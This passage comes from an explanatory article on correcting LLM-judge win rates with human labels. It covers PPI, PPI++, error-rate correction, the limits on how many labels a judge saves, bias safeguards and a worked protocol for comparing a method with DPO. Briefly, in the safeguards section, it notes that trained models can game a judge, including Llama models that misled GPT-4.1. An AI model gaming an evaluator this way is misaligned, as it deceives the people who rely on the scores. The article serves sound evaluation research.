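Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a win rate without estimating $s$ and $t$. The judge compares the answers to every prompt, and people compare the answers to a random subset. On that subset, the gap between the human and judge win rates estimates the judge's bias:

$$\hat p = \text{judge}_{\text{unlabeled}} + \left(\text{human}_{\text{labeled}}-\text{judge}_{\text{labeled}}\right)$$

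Each term is a win rate on the prompts named in the subscript. Suppose the judge gives method A a win rate of 62.5% on the unlabeled prompts. On 200 labeled prompts, the judge gives A 62% and people give it 51%. A's corrected win rate is 62.5 + (51 − 62), or 51.5%. Suppose the judge gives method B 52.5% on the unlabeled prompts. On B's labeled prompts, the judge gives it 53% and people give it 55%. B's corrected win rate is 54.5%, which puts it ahead of A.

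A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat p=\text{human}_{\text{labeled}}+\lambda\left(\text{judge}_{\text{unlabeled}}-\text{judge}_{\text{labeled}}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best $\lambda$ is higher when the judge's verdicts correlate strongly with the human ones, so a poor judge has little influence on the result.

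Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the precision of each method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table uses these formulas to show 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a model with a true win rate of 50%, 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts. It assumes the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses.

| Judge's accuracy | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | PPI | PPI++ |
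|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | ±6.9 | ±22.0 | ±8.2 | ±6.6 |
| 75% | ±6.9 | ±12.0 | ±6.9 | ±6.0 |
| 90% | ±6.9 | ±5.2 | ±4.4 | ±4.2 |

If a judge is right 75% of the time, correcting for its error rates gives a much less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels. Under the same assumptions, the judge has to be right at least 85.4% of the time for error-rate correction to beat human labels alone, according to a condition that Lee and colleagues derived. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval data, so whether the condition is met depends on the task as well as the judge.

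Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is always more precise than error-rate correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer error-rate correction, because PPI becomes biased when the labeled answers have a different true win rate from the unlabeled ones. That can happen when a company labels one dataset and reuses it for months. Error-rate correction avoids this bias by assuming that the judge's error rates stay the same across datasets.

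PPI++ is the better choice for comparing training methods. Researchers can draw the labeled prompts at random from those used in the comparison, which removes the problem Lee and colleagues raise. Assuming constant error rates is riskier, since a judge may treat two methods' answers differently.

PPI++ cannot make a comparison reliable when the judge is almost uninformative. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true lead. One possible reason is that the labeled sample was unrepresentative.

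### Can high agreement replace a correction?

Many researchers report that their judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that this practice produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

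Arawjo also shows how a real judge with "substantial agreement" could have led researchers to publish a false finding. The researchers in this scenario took care to combine several judges, test them on held-out data and have two people rate a random subset. Their mistake was to use the human ratings only to justify the judge, and not also to correct its scores.

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human ones, $\rho^2$, is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. When a model's win rate is 50% and the judge errs equally often on wins and losses, the squared correlation is

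$$\rho^2=(2a-1)^2$$

where $a$ is the judge's agreement with people. The two cutoffs then correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%. In the paper that introduced DPO, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 70% of comparisons between DPO and PPO, which gives a $\rho^2$ of at most 0.16. By this standard, it was too poor a judge for the comparison that mattered most.

Statistics that need no human labels cannot show how accurate a judge is. Zhu checked Claude Haiku 4.5's pass-or-fail decisions against known answers and found that 90% to 96% were correct, depending on the pass mark. For the same decisions, a standard dependability index was between 0.52 and 0.74. The index was similar for error-free verdicts, at 0.54 to 0.68, so it could not reveal the judge's errors.

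### Two methods that model the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far from the truth by chance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict these estimates to a plausible range. They first use the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate. They then find the failure rate and error rates that together best fit all the human and judge verdicts, while keeping each error rate within its interval.

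This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, an improvement that would otherwise take about 10% more labels. A version that estimates error rates separately for the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts reduced the error by up to 30%. Both versions assume that the labeled and unlabeled answers are independent samples from the same model. The simpler version also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all kinds of prompt.

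Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a different question: whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. This suits safety claims, such as a claim that fewer than 25% of a model's answers to dangerous requests are harmful. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

$$0.9\times 0.25+0.1\times 0.75=30\%$$

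so the judge has to report a rate clearly below 30% before researchers can conclude that the model meets the limit.

How far below depends mostly on the human labels. With 10,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels, the flagged rate has to be under 25.0%. A model would reach that with a true failure rate of 18.8%. If researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of 24.1% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those error rates the "oracle gap". With only the 100 human labels, people would have to find a failure rate below 17.9% for the model to pass, so the 10,000 judge verdicts help very little here.

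Feng and colleagues found that versions of PPI were better than their own method at recognizing safe models. They accept this disadvantage because their method shows how often the judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, which helps researchers choose a judge.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

A judge can reduce the number of human labels a comparison needs, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the reduction is limited. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ makes each human label worth at most

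$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. They also proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples of right-or-wrong verdicts, unless it uses information about the individual prompts.

Their main result is that if a judge is no better at judging than the model it evaluates is at its own task, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

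For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge catches all 100 mistakes but also rejects 100 correct answers. The judge is right 90% of the time, but half of the answers it rejects are correct. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

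In practice the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, current judges cut the number of labels needed by at most half, except when they evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved less than half of the labels for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat, but they still did not exceed half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

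A company's newest frontier model is often better than any judge available to evaluate it. On tasks where judging is about as hard as answering, the company would then still need at least half as many expert labels as it would without a judge, however many verdicts the judge produced.

Leaving out the human labels is worse, because a weaker judge can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and researchers use its answers as the answer key to score two stronger models. Both models get every question right that the judge does. The model that is right on 85% of all questions disagrees with the judge on 5% and scores 95%, while the model that is right on 90% disagrees on 10% and scores only 90%. Dorner and colleagues showed the same reversal using GPT-4's answers as the key and artificially improved versions of Claude Sonnet.

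The limit can still apply to small open models, even though today's judges are far more capable than they are, because a judge's value in estimating a win rate depends on how well it predicts human verdicts. If a model loses 80% of its comparisons with a strong baseline, a judge that always reported a loss would agree with people 80% of the time. The proof also holds with wins and losses exchanged, so a judge with agreement of 80% or less can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In a direct match between two similar models, a judge with balanced errors saves 25% of the labels at 75% agreement and 16% at 70% agreement.

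The limit is looser when judging is much easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can make each expert label worth at most four. Checking whether an answer follows a list of explicit instructions may be such a task. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit also applies to human judges. Crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they evaluate save just as few expert labels.

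### Which safeguards address which errors?

Statistical corrections reveal a judge's overall bias but do not improve the judge itself. Other safeguards are meant to prevent particular errors, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Tuning a training method with one judge and testing it with another reduces the risk of choosing settings that raise the first judge's scores without improving the model. There is little direct evidence of how much this helps when comparing training methods. It fails if the two judges share weaknesses, as when Llama models trained against other judges also misled GPT-4.1. Researchers also need to separate the human labels used to improve a judge from those used to test it, because a judge will probably look too good on labels that guided its own prompt. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the two sets.

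Using several judges from different model families can reduce favoritism towards one family, provided that their errors are not too similar. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by giving each of ten judges a different criterion, such as truthfulness or clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in preference scores, the average of all ten explained 50%, and a learned combination explained 58%. However, the preferences came from a language model prompted to answer as various characters, from a child to a CEO, so the results are weak evidence about real people's preferences. The study also did not test whether judges from different families correct one another. A learned combination would also need human labels to set its weights.

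**Explicit criteria and reasoning.** A judge may overlook an important flaw if it is told only to pick the better answer. Soumik tested judges on MT-Bench with instructions to analyze both answers step by step. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points without any extra calls to the model. That was most of the gain from a fuller procedure, in which the judge also scored several criteria and compared the answers in both orders. The fuller procedure raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, the highest in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved less, and their gains could be due to chance.

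At the prices in the study, judging 805 prompts this way would cost about $0.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $12 with Claude, so cost is no longer a good reason to use a bare prompt. But even the best combination's verdicts differed from people's on 29% of comparisons.

Checklists also help researchers locate a judge's mistakes. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for ten claims each. It marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present, but only 0.1% of the present claims as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so rewriting those items might remove many of the errors. An overall verdict on which answer is better would not have identified them.

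Including a correct reference answer in the prompt can keep a judge from accepting a plausible mistake, as it usually did when GPT-4 judged math answers. But someone has to write or check the reference answers. If they come from a model weaker than the ones being compared, the judge may penalize correct answers, as in the example where the better model scored lower.

Benchmarks with verifiable answers can reveal a loss of accuracy that a judge misses. They cover only part of what people want from an assistant, so they are most useful alongside a judge's verdict.

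Correcting a judge's scores for length reduces the reward for padding, but it can make a ranking worse if the better answers are longer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each prompt. With the correction, the judge identified 52% of the two best answers, down from 58% without it. The labels for the best answers came from GPT-4, which also favored detail, so the drop may partly reflect GPT-4's own bias. The correction helped on LLMBar, where people had labeled the answers and length was misleading. A researcher with human labels can check whether the better answers are longer before using the correction.

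**Human review of disagreements.** When judges disagree, the answers are often close or hard to assess, so these are good cases for people to examine. But this review misses errors that all the judges make, and it produces a biased sample. Suppose two judges agree on 800 of 1,000 prompts and disagree on 200, and people review 100 from each group. If people prefer method B on 50% of the first group and 60% of the second, B's win rate over all the prompts is

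$$0.8\times 50\%+0.2\times 60\%=52\%$$

Averaging the 200 reviews without these weights would give 55%, and reviewing only the disagreements would give 60%. Researchers can therefore give difficult cases extra attention, but they also need to sample cases where the judges agree and weight the results accordingly.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

The simplest way to test whether a new method, B, produces better assistants than DPO is to compare the two directly. Each human comparison then covers one answer from each method, so one set of labels is enough to correct the judge's verdict.

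Before training, the researchers write down the claim they want to test and the smallest lead that would matter, along with the following choices:

- the starting model, the training data, the number of runs and the number of settings they will try for each method
- one set of prompts for tuning and another for the final test
- the judge, its exact instructions, and how to treat ties and reversed verdicts
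- the number of human labels, who will provide them, and a random choice of which prompts they will cover
- the tests of accuracy and safety, and how large a drop on each would defeat the claim

The researchers tune both methods equally without using the final judge, which should come from a different family than the model that labeled the training data. They then train five models with each method and pair them by random seed. The test has 2,400 new prompts, divided equally among the five pairs. The judge compares the two answers to each prompt twice, once in each order. For 400 randomly chosen prompts, people compare the same answers without knowing which method produced each one or what the judge decided.

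Suppose there are no ties and the human sample comes out like this:

| | Judge prefers B | Judge prefers DPO |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer B | 170 | 40 |
| People prefer DPO | 60 | 130 |

On the other 2,000 prompts, the judge picks B 58% of the time. The raw margin of error is ±2.2 points, so a researcher who stopped here would report a clear win for B.

The human labels tell a less certain story. On the 400 labeled prompts, the judge prefers B 57.5% of the time and people prefer it 52.5% of the time. The best weight for the judge's verdicts is about 0.42, so the PPI++ estimate is

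$$52.5\%+0.42\times(58\%-57.5\%)=52.7\%$$

The margin of error is ±4.4 points, so B's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48.3% to 57.1%. With the human labels alone, the margin would have been ±4.9 points. The 2,000 judge verdicts improved precision about as much as 105 more human labels would have. To shrink the margin to the estimated lead of 2.7 points, the researchers would need a little over 1,000 human labels and five times that many prompts with only a judge verdict.

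This margin covers the choice of prompts but only partly covers variation between training runs, so the researchers should also report B's win rate for each of the five pairs. If B won only because of one unusually good run, they would need more runs before making a claim about the method. To make a general claim, they would need to repeat the experiment with other starting models and datasets.

In a checklist for statistical reporting, Fiedler asks researchers to state whether a result is raw or corrected, how many human labels they used, whether the compared models shared those labels, and the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. In this example, the judge recognized 81% of B's true wins and 68% of its true losses, so it leaned towards B. Fiedler also advises researchers to weaken their claim when these checks give poor results, and warns against searching for the correction that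 gives the most favorable result.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide 45 questions about how researchers chose, tested and used a judge. Several would expose choices that papers on training methods often leave out:

- which other judges and prompts the researchers tried, and what results they gave
- whether the researchers changed the criteria after seeing the judge's results, and why they stopped adjusting it
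- the judge's exact version and the date they used it
- whether an open model could replace a proprietary judge
- what the criteria fail to measure

The researchers should also publish the answers and individual verdicts, so others can judge the answers again when the original model is no longer available. In this example, they could report that the judge preferred B and that people may slightly prefer it. They could not yet claim that people prefer B, and a claim that B makes models safer would depend on the separate safety tests.
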